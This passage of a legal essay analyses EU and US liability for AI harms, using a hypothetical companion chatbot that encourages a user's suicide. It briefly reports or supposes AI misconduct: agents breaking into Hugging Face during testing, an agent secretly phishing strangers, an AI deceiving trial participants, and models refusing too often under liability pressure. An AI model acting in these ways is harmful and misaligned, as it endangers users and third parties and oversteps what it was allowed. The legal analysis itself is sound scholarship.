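The European Union has already legislated, though more cautiously, in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a product liability directive from 1985. The new directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were careful, and its definition of a product expressly includes software. Under Article 10(1), the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The rest of Article 10 sets out when a court must presume some of this.

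The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December". Because the 1985 directive still covers only products from before 9 December, neither directive would have covered a product launched on the 9th. A corrigendum (official correction) of 7 May 2026 fixed this.

Suppose the man in the chatbot case lived in Germany and confided in a free companion app. A German deployer launched the app in January 2027, using a model from a Californian developer. The directive covers products that a company gives away, and it covers death and "medically recognised damage to psychological health". The man's right to compensation can pass to his family. The deployer counts as the app's manufacturer because it put its name on the app, and the developer counts as the manufacturer of a component. If the model was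 defective and made the app defective, both companies are liable and the family can claim the whole loss from either.

If the app had come out in November 2026, the 1985 directive would still govern the claim. Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that lawyers disputed whether software was a product under that directive. The family might avoid the dispute if a later update had substantially changed the app, because the explanatory recitals of *Directive 2024/2853* treat a substantially modified product as reaching the market again on the date of the change.

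The family would probably start with Article 9. A claimant who has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure, and a transcript in which a chatbot encourages suicide should meet that threshold. The deployer and developer would then have to hand over relevant evidence they hold, such as safety-test results and records of similar conversations. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also require the evidence in an understandable form, which under recital 42 may mean that the company has to compile new documents from the evidence it holds. This is a considerable change in countries whose courts traditionally order little disclosure. Belgium's government has acknowledged that the requirement goes beyond the country's existing rules, as Reed Smith reports in *EU Product Liability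 Directive* (2026).

If a company fails to disclose what Article 9 requires, Article 10(2)(a) obliges the court to presume that the product was defective. This addresses the kind of secrecy that Baron Bramwell suspected in Boadle, but it does less about opacity. A developer that hands over every file can avoid this presumption even if it cannot explain why the model produced the harmful output. Explaining it may take new research on the model, which is different from compiling existing evidence.

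Article 10(2)(b) adds a presumption of defect where the product does not comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Recital 46 includes products that lack legally required means of logging their own operation. A company therefore cannot improve its position by leaving out required logging that would have shown what happened.

### Obvious malfunctions and likely defects

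The family's best argument may be Article 10(2)(c). It requires a court to presume a defect, subject to rebuttal by the defendant, if the claimant shows that "an obvious malfunction" caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances. Recital 46 gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes, which is very similar to Gladys Escola's accident. This European provision resembles the American malfunction doctrine but is stronger, because Section 3 allows a jury to infer a defect without requiring it to.

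The recital justifies the rule with the case in which a defect's existence is "undisputed", but an AI company will almost always dispute that its product was defective. In the chatbot case, the company might point to dozens of earlier messages in which the chatbot urged the man to call a helpline, and argue that a system that usually responds well has not obviously malfunctioned. The family would answer that a bottle that explodes after a month of normal use has still malfunctioned. I doubt judges in every country would resolve this the same way.

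Foreseeable use should be easier for the family to prove. It includes any use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", and lonely people predictably confide in companion apps. The family still has to prove that the malfunction caused the death. Article 10(3) may help once a court has accepted that the app was defective, because the court must then presume causation if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. Under Recital 47, judges decide this mainly by looking at similar cases. The existing lawsuits over suicides contain allegations rather than findings, so they are of little help to a judge yet.

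Suppose instead that the chatbot never told the man to die, but for weeks it agreed with his bleakest remarks and talked him out of ringing his sister. No single message is an obvious malfunction, and after disclosure the family's expert still cannot tell whether the model has a flaw. Article 10(4) is for cases like this. The court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that what it is to presume is likely but faces "excessive difficulties" in proving it, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity.

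An opaque model makes the first condition easy to meet. Recital 48 lists machine learning among the complex technologies that a court should consider, and its examples of complex causal links include one that would require the claimant "to explain the inner workings of an AI system". The claimant must argue that the difficulties are excessive but need not prove it or explain what about the system makes proof so hard.

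Opacity does not help the family meet the second condition, that a defect is likely. For that, they need evidence about how the chatbot behaves, which disclosure might supply. The deployer's records could contain complaints from other users whom the chatbot had steered away from their relatives, or a test report warning that the model tended to agree with despairing people. If the records contain nothing like this, the family has only an ambiguous transcript and a model that nobody understands, and the court has no ground for the presumption.

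How much Article 10(4) helps depends on what "likely" means, which the directive does not define. The recital contrasts it with national standards of proof that often call for a high degree of probability. In Germany, where a judge must ordinarily be convinced that a fact is true, the provision would help the family considerably. In Ireland, a claimant already wins by showing that a defect is more likely than not, so the provision would change little unless Irish judges read "likely" as a lower standard. According to Reed Smith, Finland and Sweden have drafted wording less demanding than "excessive difficulties". Courts may have to decide whether the directive permits this wording, since it generally forbids national rules that are stricter or more lenient than its own.

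A different provision matters if the deployer had bought a distress detector, a separate program meant to spot suicidal users and bring in a human. Under Article 7(1), a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. If a product's "very purpose" is to prevent damage, the court must also consider any failure to fulfil that purpose under Article 7(2)(i). Recital 33 gives the example of a smoke alarm. A detector that stayed silent through weeks of talk about suicide is much like a smoke alarm that failed to sound in a fire, and the family could make that argument without knowing anything about the detector's code. The court would still weigh the failure as only one of several circumstances, which may reduce the "perfection tax" on safety measures that Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, fears from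 a comparable American rule. The provision fits the chatbot itself poorly because the chatbot has other purposes.

### Rebuttal and undiscoverable defects

Article 10(5) lets the defendant rebut any of these presumptions, and the defendant can also contest the facts that gave rise to them. The developer might show that the transcript is incomplete, or that the family's difficulties were not excessive because a simple test on the disclosed model would have answered the question. If those arguments fail, it has to show that the product was as safe as people were entitled to expect. Test results would help, but the most convincing rebuttal would explain what produced the output. The developer may be unable to give that explanation, so at this stage the model's opacity hurts the developer instead of the family.

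Under Article 11(1)(e), a company is not liable, even for an established defect, if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Lawyers call this the development risk defence. AI developers might seem to have an unusually strong claim to this defence, because interpretability research can explain only some of what models do.

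However, the defence concerns whether anyone could have discovered that the defect existed, which does not require knowing its mechanism. Testers can find out that a chatbot encourages suicidal users by running simulated conversations with it, as a bottler can find weak glass by raising the pressure. The standard is also the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a developer cannot rely on its own ignorance. The defence is more plausible for a failure that appears only after an unusual sequence of messages that no feasible test would have included.

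Knowledge gained after launch can also count against the developer. Recital 52 refers to the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control, and a company that can update a chatbot keeps control of it after launch. If other users had reported the same behaviour a month before the man died, the developer could hardly argue that the defect was undiscoverable. For much the same reason, Article 11(2) prevents a manufacturer from escaping liability by arguing that a software update under its control introduced the defect later.

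The defence also varies by country, because Article 18 lets member states depart from it. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. A claimant could therefore succeed in Finland with evidence that would not be enough in Germany.

### National laws and the directive that the Commission withdrew

A directive generally binds private companies only through national legislation, which member states had to pass by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve more countries had draft laws, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament then passed its law on 8 October, and it appeared in the official gazette on 27 October, according to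 Januschewsky, who found on 4 December that Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament. In a country that misses the deadline, judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but that may not be enough to create a presumption.

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive alongside the product liability reform. In *The European AI Liability Directives*, Hacker (2022) criticised the two proposals as half-hearted. For fault-based claims, the AI Liability Directive would have let courts order disclosure about AI systems and presume causation in some cases where a company had broken its legal duties. The Commission dropped it from its work programme on 11 February 2025, citing "no foreseeable agreement", according to AI Standard of Care's *EU AI Act Liability*.

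The loss matters most to people product liability does not protect. Directive 2024/2853 covers death, injury, and some damage to property and data, so applicants like Mobley could not use it to claim for a job they were denied. They depend on national law and whatever help it gives them when evidence is missing.

On 22 October 2026, the parties that usually support Commission president Ursula von der Leyen split over whether to revive AI liability rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called withdrawing the rules "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes at home, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act, the EU's main AI regulation, already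 provides a full rulebook.

The product directive already treats software much as it treats phone chargers, so the charger is not the best argument for a new law. Van Sparrentak identifies a clearer gap in calling for liability during testing and development. Under the directive, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. That defence could cover incidents during testing, such as the evaluation that summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Kokalari's answer does not close this gap either. The AI Act regulates companies but does not itself give an injured person a claim for damages, although a breach of its safety requirements might support the presumption in Article 10(2)(b). In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, an interview with Jahangir (2026) a few days earlier, the Italian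 Socialist Brando Benifei had raised the further difficulty of assigning responsibility among the many companies that contribute to one AI system.

### Whether opacity is evidence of a defect

One objection to all these rules is that opacity shows a lack of evidence, not a defect. The barrel's fall in Byrne v Boadle was itself evidence of negligence, because barrels seldom fall from well-run warehouses. But large models that work well are as opaque as those that work badly, so a court cannot infer a defect from opacity alone.

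The objection has little force against the directive. Under Article 10(4), complexity affects how much proof is required, but the claimant must still supply it. Recital 48 states the aim of "avoiding a reversal of the burden of proof". Article 10(2)(c) depends on the malfunction, so it would apply equally to a product that engineers understood completely.

Hiller and Sewell are more open to this objection because their conditions do not require any sign that something went wrong. They reply in part that the presumption reflects common sense about probability, so if certain forms of AI are often biased, a court may start by assuming that this one is. The claim that bias is common could be true of hiring software and false of a system that reads scans. To the extent that it is true, the presumption rests on bias rather than opacity.

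Their other reply, which appeals to fairness, is stronger. When nobody can find out what happened, someone has to bear the loss, and the ordinary rule leaves it with the injured person. Hiller and Sewell would place it on the company that chose to build or sell an opaque system. Gibson made a similar choice in *Ybarra*, when he required the doctors and nurses to explain an injury that their unconscious patient could not. A hiring vendor often has a choice, since it could use a simple scoring formula that anyone can read. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot has no transparent model that is comparably capable. If it cannot explain its model or show by testing that the model was sound, it cannot rebut the presumption, and will be liable for harmful outputs whether or not there was a defect. Somebody might defend that result, but would have to argue openly from policy, as Traynor did in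 *Escola*, rather than present it as a conclusion about what probably happened.

Some plaintiffs try to avoid the objection by arguing that opacity is itself the defect. CLM, a trade publisher for insurance-claims managers, describes their theory that a product that makes its own decisions but cannot explain them is unreasonably dangerous, because nobody can monitor, audit or correct it in real time. On this theory, every advanced model has a design defect, including those that have never hurt anyone. The family in the chatbot case would also have to connect the opacity to the death. A monitoring program can flag a conversation about suicide even if nobody understands the model's internals, so the problem may have been that the app lacked a monitor, and the family could argue directly that this was a design flaw.

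## The view that a harmful output need not be a malfunction

Suppose the deployer in the chatbot case had installed a monitor to flag conversations about suicide, and the monitor missed this one. Mark Geistfeld, a professor at New York University School of Law, thinks that under current American definitions every such miss would be a malfunction, and the company would have to pay for it no matter how good its monitor was. In *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, a July 2026 article, he argues that courts should instead ask what a properly warned consumer would have expected of the product.

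### Airbags and instructions not to crash

Geistfeld traces the problem to the common assumption that the drafters of Section 402A had manufacturing defects in mind. The 1998 Restatement on product liability builds on that assumption and defines a manufacturing defect as a departure from the product's design, and therefore from what the manufacturer evidently intended. Because nearly all malfunctions in physical goods come from manufacturing defects, the Restatement defines malfunctions in the same way. This made the older consumer-expectations test look redundant.

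The definition works well for an airbag, which a manufacturer designs to inflate in response to particular physical triggers. Suppose the trigger is a frontal collision at 25 kilometres an hour or more. If a driver hits a wall at 50 and the airbag stays folded, it has malfunctioned. If she hits the wall at 20 and breaks her nose on the steering wheel because the airbag stays folded, it has not malfunctioned, since its designers meant it to stay folded at that speed. She can still argue that they set the threshold too high, but that is a claim about the design.

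Developers usually state an AI safety measure as a harm to prevent, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content", so the outcome they intend is the safe one. A self-driving car that skids on black ice into a lamp post has departed from that intention. Under the 1998 definition it has therefore malfunctioned, even if no driver or computer could have kept it on the road. Geistfeld calls the resulting liability a "perfection tax" because developers could avoid it only with a flawless safety measure.

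An airbag also has a goal, to protect the driver, and a court could describe either product by its goal or its mechanism. An engineer can write down the airbag's mechanism without mentioning the goal, but nobody can do that for a neural network trained to recognise dangerous replies, because nobody knows what rule it follows. The goal may be the only statement of the designers' intent that a judge can read, so the perfection tax arises partly because the network is opaque.

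A developer could try to avoid liability by writing a numerical target into the specification, such as blocking 99.9% of the dangerous replies in a standard test. Failing to block a single dangerous reply would then be consistent with the design. But a judge might not accept that figure as the developer's evident intention if customers had seen only an advertisement for a safe chatbot.

### A filter that blocks 99.9% of dangerous replies

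The numbers in this example are invented. A chatbot drafts a million dangerous replies a year, and a filter blocks 99.9% of them before users see them. The other 1,000 get through, and ten of those cause a serious injury, each costing $2 million on average. Without the filter, there would be 10,000 such injuries.

If every miss is a malfunction, the developer owes $20 million and cannot defend itself by showing how well the filter works. A rival with no filter has no safety measure that could fail to work as its maker intended. People injured by the rival's chatbot would have to prove a design defect, which usually means paying experts to show that a reasonable alternative existed, and many would give up or settle for little. Each injured person would therefore have an easier case against the company that tried to prevent the harm.

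The rival is still in a worse position than this comparison suggests. It faces up to 10,000 claims, and a filter that a competitor already uses is strong evidence of a reasonable alternative design. Strict liability also gives a company with a filter a reason to improve it, since blocking 99.99% of dangerous replies would cut its bill from $20 million to $2 million. The tax probably does most damage when a company is considering a safety measure that no competitor has, because people could sue if the measure failed but could not easily blame the company for leaving it out.

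### What a warned consumer expects

Geistfeld proposes returning to the original meaning of Section 402A. Building on research by the torts scholar Michael Green, Geistfeld argues that the section rests on a kind of warranty, a promise about a product's performance that the law reads into its sale. Under an ordinary contract warranty, an injured person may lose because they had no contract with the defendant, they did not notify the seller in time, or the seller disclaimed the warranty. The warranty in Section 402A belongs to tort law and has none of those limits. A product breaches it by malfunctioning in a way that frustrates consumers' expectations.

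A court would then ask whether the filter performed more dangerously than consumers would expect after an adequate warning about its inherent dangers. Warned consumers know that some risk remains, so an injury alone does not show a malfunction. If the developer had told users that about one in a thousand dangerous replies gets through, it would not be liable merely because one did. But if the true figure was one in fifty, the filter was more dangerous than those users expected, and the developer would be liable however carefully it had built the filter.

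A family that has seen only one reply that the filter missed cannot tell which of these two filters was in use. It would need the developer's records, or enough similar incidents to estimate how often the filter misses. A test based only on performance can therefore still leave the plaintiff dependent on the defendant's evidence.

The suicide case is easier because the kind of failure matters as well as the rate. People who use a companion app may expect tactless or mistaken replies, but not weeks of encouragement to kill themselves, even if the app carries the usual notice that a chatbot can make mistakes. Under Geistfeld's test, the family would have a good argument that the chatbot malfunctioned, without showing what inside the model was responsible.

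Under Geistfeld's test, the malfunction would also itself be the defect, so the developer could not defend itself by proving that it had taken care. Ramakrishnan treats a behavioural malfunction only as evidence of carelessness, which the developer may rebut. A family that satisfies Geistfeld's test is therefore in a stronger position than one that satisfies Ramakrishnan's.

The cook who got food poisoning after asking a chatbot about storage times would probably lose a defect claim, because consumers who know that chatbots make mistakes expect some wrong answers. The cook would need to show that such errors were more common or more dangerous than users had reason to think. A definition based on intention could instead turn every factual error into a malfunction, since the developer certainly intended its chatbot to give correct answers.

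The cook's case might not reach that question. Geistfeld has since written about whether AI systems are products, which are subject to strict liability for defects, or services, which are subject to negligence law. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Geistfeld on When Information Functions as a Product* (2026), courts decide by asking whether a system's informational outputs function like tangible products, but Geistfeld thinks this established approach still lacks a foundation. If a court classed food advice as a service, the cook would have to prove carelessness, and consumers' expectations would matter much less.

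### Self-driving cars with a disclosed crash risk

Geistfeld made a related argument about self-driving cars in 2017. The operating system is in effect the single driver of a whole fleet of identical cars, so a court can judge its driving by the fleet's record instead of the circumstances of one crash. If testing before sale shows that the fleet is at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles, the manufacturer has met its obligation to design the system reasonably safely. It must also warn buyers about the remaining risk. In *Where Tech Meets Tort*, Pankey (2023) writes that Geistfeld thought adequate testing would answer a claim of defective design, while the warning would "defeat claims of product malfunction".

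Suppose, again with invented figures, that human drivers have one injury crash every million miles and the fleet has one every two million. Over 200 million miles, the fleet would have about 100 such crashes and human drivers about 200. Someone injured in one of the fleet's 100 crashes cannot argue that the crash itself shows a defect, because even a reasonably safe fleet has about that many. If the fleet had 400 crashes, its record would be strong evidence that something was wrong, although no single crash would show it.

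Geistfeld would have the manufacturer disclose the car's risk-adjusted annual insurance premium to make the risk easier to understand. Insurers could set one premium for the whole fleet because the cars all drive alike, and buyers could use it to compare the safety of different models.

This argument covers only a "fully functioning" operating system. Pankey explains that the manufacturer would remain strictly liable for crashes caused by faulty hardware, programming errors or, with a caveat, hackers. After an unexplained crash, a court may not know whether the system was fully functioning. A trained model may contain no separate programming error to find, because the same parameters produce both good and bad driving. Whichever side had to prove whether the system was fully functioning would then probably lose.

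The disclosed risk is also a good reply to a claim of malfunction only for the kinds of crash it measures. If a car drives at full speed into a parked fire engine in daylight, an average made up mostly of minor collisions at junctions is little help in judging whether the car malfunctioned.

The argument is harder to apply to chatbots than to cars, because chatbots have no baseline comparable to human driving and no unit of exposure as obvious as miles. A chatbot's developer could report harmful replies per million conversations or per million conversations with suicidal users, and the second figure would probably be far higher. Geistfeld wanted the federal road safety regulator to set testing standards, because manufacturers could not tell from tort law how much testing was enough. A regulator that did the same for chatbots would have to decide how often a chatbot may encourage suicide and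 still count as reasonably safe.

### Whether warnings can excuse everything

If warnings lower expectations, a developer might try to use them to escape liability altogether. A chatbot's opening screen could state that it may give false information, encourage self-harm and confirm delusions. A user who clicked "accept" could then hardly claim to be surprised if it did any of these things.

Geistfeld's account offers a partial answer, because a seller cannot disclaim the tort warranty. A court would have to distinguish a warning from a disclaimer, and could do so by asking whether the notice helps users form an accurate expectation. A statement that about one in a thousand dangerous replies gets through would help. A list of everything that might go wrong gives users no idea how likely any of it is, so it serves mainly to disclaim responsibility. Accurate warnings would also reduce sales,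 because few parents would give a teenager an app with a label stating the odds that it would encourage suicide.

Even with a good warning, a manufacturer could still face a design claim. Geistfeld's 2017 proposal required adequate testing as well as a warning, so a manufacturer could not sell an unreasonably dangerous car merely by disclosing the danger. This protection would help the family in the chatbot case less, because if the warning defeats their malfunction claim, they may have to prove a reasonable alternative design, which the malfunction doctrine would not have required.

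Warnings are also a poor guide to the expectations of people who never saw them. A woman whose son kills her after a chatbot confirms his delusions, for example, may never have used the chatbot. Ramakrishnan would count the clear safety expectations of third parties, and worries that product liability gives too much weight to consumers' interests. Under Geistfeld's proposal for cars, a bystander could sue for negligence if the manufacturer failed to treat bystanders and consumers equally when designing the car. The woman's family could make a similar argument about a chatbot, but would again need evidence about how the developer designed it.

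Some judges may also reject the idea that everybody knows AI is unreliable. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court rejected the defence that users generally know that AI-generated information "should not be blindly trusted". The court treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business, so the ruling does not decide what makes a product defective, but it suggests that a vague warning may be a weak defence.

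Warnings are most convincing as a defense when users can guard against the error. The cook could have checked the storage time on a food agency's website. But a man in despair may be unable to discount what a chatbot tells him about whether to go on living, even if he once read that it might be wrong. If courts judge a warning partly by whether its readers could act on it, developers will find it hard to rely on a warning in the suicide case.

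### A flaw that every copy shares

A separate objection is that the malfunction doctrine developed for flaws in single units. When one bottle in ten thousand explodes, the contrast with the other 9,999 is evidence that something was wrong with it. Copies of a model normally provide no such contrast, because they all contain the same numbers. A damaged copy on one server would be an exception, and engineers could often detect it by comparing it with the original.

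A flaw shared by every copy of a model may have benefits for a court to weigh, whereas a crack in a bottle benefits nobody. A model's tendency to agree with its users may comfort thousands of lonely people and also lead it to agree with a man who thinks he should die. Calling that tendency a defect makes every copy defective, including those that are helping people. Courts normally compare a design's benefits and dangers before reaching that conclusion, and inferring a defect from one terrible conversation would skip the comparison.

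Ramakrishnan accepts that these failures are probably not manufacturing defects, but argues that the reason for easing the plaintiff's burden also applies to design defects. If a product has clearly malfunctioned, making the injured person prove how it failed is wasteful, whether the flaw is in one unit or all of them. Courts already reason this way. Ramakrishnan cites Twerski and James Henderson, who drafted the product liability Restatement together and observed that most of the cases courts cite to support the consumer-expectations test resemble res ipsa loquitur cases. The legal scholar Douglas Kysar criticises their position but agrees with that description.

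The commentary to Section 3 of the Restatement also allows the inference of a defect for design failures, such as a hypothetical aircraft whose wings fall off during normal flight because of its design.

This reply is persuasive when no plausible benefit could justify the failure, as when an aircraft loses its wings. A chatbot that tells a suicidal man to go ahead comes close to this. Only a very limited model would be unable to discuss suicide without recommending it, so a developer could not easily argue that preventing every such response would make the chatbot useless to people who need to talk about suicide. The reply is weaker for the chatbot that merely agreed with the man's bleak remarks, because a jury would need to know how much worse a less agreeable model would have served its other users.

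Much of this objection does not apply to Geistfeld's theory, which defines a defect by how the product performs rather than by whether it departs from a blueprint. All copies of a model can be more dangerous than consumers expect. The objection is therefore strongest against the 1998 definition, which Geistfeld also rejects.

### The American Law Institute's project

Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan are reporters, the scholars responsible for drafting, on the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, which the Institute's governing council approved in October 2024. The Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* initially covers only bodily injury and property damage, which would include a death after a chatbot's encouragement but not a rejected job application.

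Geistfeld explained at the launch that the Institute is writing "principles" because there were too few AI cases to restate. Ballard Spahr's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026) quotes Geistfeld as saying the aim is to work out what existing law, "properly adapted to this new technology, would require". Like the Restatements, the principles would not bind a court unless it adopted them.

In May 2026 Ballard Spahr reported that the American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* was still in development, but that preliminary drafts were already influencing legal and academic discussion. The drafts are not open to the public, and members and project participants must sign in to see them. The Institute does publish a long list of the people involved, who include judges, law professors, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

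The Institute's blog features both reporters' articles, with a notice that its posts do not necessarily represent the Institute's position. The perfection tax and the behavioural malfunction are therefore the reporters' own ideas, whatever the drafts contain. If the principles address malfunctions, the two reporters will have to agree on whether a developer can defend itself by proving that it took care. Ramakrishnan's rule allows this defence and Geistfeld's does not.

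## The view that strict liability or direct proof makes the inference unnecessary

Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan would both have the family in the chatbot case show that the chatbot malfunctioned. Other scholars think that step is unnecessary. Some would make developers of advanced AI pay for the harm it causes even if nobody was careless and the model had no defect. Others argue that families can prove carelessness or a defect directly, using the developer's documents, its safety tests and the safer designs it could have chosen. If either group is right, courts have little need to infer a defect from an unexplained output.

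### Strict liability for advanced AI

The law already imposes strict liability for unusually dangerous activities. Someone who blasts rock with dynamite must pay for a neighbour's injuries even if he took every reasonable precaution. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil compares developing frontier AI (the most advanced models) with blasting and keeping a pet tiger.

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues for strict liability on the grounds that a developer profits from a powerful model while other people bear much of the risk. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would have a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

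*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) argues that courts ask narrow questions about care in negligence cases. If an SUV driver runs over a pedestrian, a court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts to ask whether AI developers used well-established safety techniques, but not whether they should have built such a model at all, given how little anyone knows about making it safe. A developer that followed standard practice would then avoid liability, so negligence law would give it no financial reason to invent better methods. Weil argues that strict liability would provide that reason, and lists interpretability research among the measures it might encourage.

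According to *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (Geistfeld, 2026), many tort scholars have concluded that it will ordinarily be infeasible to prove negligence or a defect in an opaque AI system, and mainstream theory treats this as a reason for strict liability. Under strict liability, a family would have to prove neither, so it would not need to know why the chatbot wrote what it did. Weil adds that strict liability is easier for courts to apply, because they would not have to decide what reasonable care requires in a highly technical field.

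Proposed laws don't go as far as these arguments. Weil helped design Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which would apply, for example, if a user told an AI agent to start a profitable internet business and the agent secretly stole strangers' identities through phishing emails. The victims could recover from the developer by proving that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human did it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could have foreseen it. If the tort required a state of mind, the court would presume that the agent had the state of mind a jury would infer in a human, unless the developer rebutted the presumption.

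The bill covers conduct similar to that in Ramakrishnan's first definition of a behavioural malfunction, but the conduct leads to liability rather than to an inference of carelessness. Weil presents the bill as protection for innocent third parties, so it might not help the family of a man who was himself the user.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model state bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm and bar the defense that a model acted "unexpectedly or contrary to its design". Catastrophic harm includes the deaths of 100 or more people, serious injury to 500, and property damage above $1 billion. Deaths caused by any of a developer's models over twelve months can be counted together, so a hundred suicides in a year might qualify. To rely on the law after a single suicide, the family would have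 to prove that the developer's models had caused at least ninety-nine other deaths, which may be harder than proving that one chatbot was badly designed.

### The costs of strict liability

Geistfeld objects that strict liability can make customers pay for insurance they already have. Many injured people have health insurance. When a company is liable, its own insurance pays for losses that the injured person's policy also covers, and customers bear the cost through higher prices. Suppose, with invented figures, that strict liability made a chatbot safer by an amount worth $3 a year to each subscriber but added $10 to the annual subscription, $8 of which paid for medical costs that subscribers' health insurance already covered. Subscribers would be paying $10 for $3 of safety and $2 of new cover. Geistfeld concludes that strict liability could leave the people it is meant to protect worse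 off, even if it reduced injuries.

This objection has less force in the suicide case, because health insurance does not replace a dead man's income, and for bystanders, who would be protected without paying for a subscription. *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) predicts that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, since existing policies already cover some of it and specialised cover should grow as cyber insurance did. But that prediction is mainly about whether companies can buy insurance, while Geistfeld's objection is that customers may pay for the same cover twice.

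Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability would make developers pay for all the harm their models do, although they capture only part of the benefit. For example, a chatbot's accurate answer about the safe dose of a common medicine may be valuable to thousands of people, but a developer that charges a flat subscription earns nothing extra for giving it. If the developer had to pay whenever a user used such an answer to harm themselves, it might train the model to refuse far too often. Under negligence, it would pay only when giving the answer was unjustified. Ramakrishnan thinks liability has probably driven some useful vaccines off the market or reduced their production.

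Weil would reward such benefits with grants, tax credits and prizes, and still make developers pay for harm. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not affect the decision about the medicine question, because the developer would get the money whether or not its model answered. A subsidy tied to particular answers might work, but it would be very hard to administer. Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree on the facts. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) states that developers and their customers "largely capture the benefits" of more capable AI, which would leave less for a subsidy to correct.

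Encouraging suicide benefits nobody, so Ramakrishnan's objection hardly applies to the chatbot case. Ramakrishnan accepts that the objection mostly wouldn't apply to strict liability confined to egregious malfunctions. But a court would then have to decide which outputs were malfunctions, which is the question strict liability was supposed to avoid.

Limiting strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities would probably exclude the chatbot, because talking to lonely people is not such a capability, though designing a new pathogen might be. Strict liability might not cover the more dangerous capabilities either, because the Restatement (Third) excludes activities in common usage and Ramakrishnan expects many developers to have models with them soon. Weil answers that training frontier models is clearly not in common usage, at least with current technology, because it takes enormous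 computing resources. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (Henderson, 2026) opposes strict liability for AI as a whole, partly because an AI-enabled treadmill and an AI demolition robot pose very different risks.

Ramakrishnan argued that strict liability gives a company no reason to reduce the severity of a disaster that would bankrupt it. Weil would address this by charging companies for near misses. Suppose an AI system running a clinical trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. A jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Weil would add $20 million in punitive damages to each participant's compensation, so the company would pay for the larger risk while still solvent.

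Each award would be 200 times the compensation, and courts have been reluctant to allow high multiples. They also normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, which Weil thinks plaintiffs could seldom prove in AI cases. Courts or legislatures would have to change those rules, and juries would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened.

Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about unforeseeable outputs. In a 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that negligence law fails when harm comes from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent", because a court cannot name a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows,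 or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer responded to a complaint about a model's dangerous misbehaviour by arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. The developers said they had taken reasonable precautions. This defence is probably wise, because a jury might be harsher on a company that admitted releasing something it could not control. It also makes the lawsuit a dispute about precautions, which a family can investigate without understanding the model.

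### Proving a bad design without explaining the model

Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, thinks product liability can already handle opaque AI. *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (Sharkey, 2024) proposes that courts look for the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. Courts would decide whether the developer or the user was better placed to prevent the harm, without having to attribute each output to one of them. In the chatbot case this favours the family, because a company can monitor conversations for signs of distress and a man in despair can hardly be expected to supervise his chatbot.

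The approach may not settle a dispute between a developer and a deployer. In *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), the US Supreme Court considered who should warn workers about asbestos parts that one company made and another company's equipment needed. Six justices thought the equipment's manufacturer was often better placed to warn them and three thought the maker of the parts was, although both sides were looking for the party that could avoid the harm most cheaply. Judges could easily disagree about chatbots too, because a developer can retrain its model but a deployer may know its users better.

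Most American courts use some form of the risk-utility test to decide whether a design is defective, according to *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024). Suppose the family's expert proposes a monitor that reads each conversation and, if it detects a risk of suicide, stops the chatbot and displays a crisis line. These figures are invented. The expert runs 10,000 simulated conversations with suicidal users, and the chatbot encourages suicide in 50 of them. With the monitor, the number falls to five. In another 10,000 conversations with users who are not suicidal, the monitor wrongly interrupts 100, many of them with novelists and students. The monitor costs a tenth of a cent per conversation.

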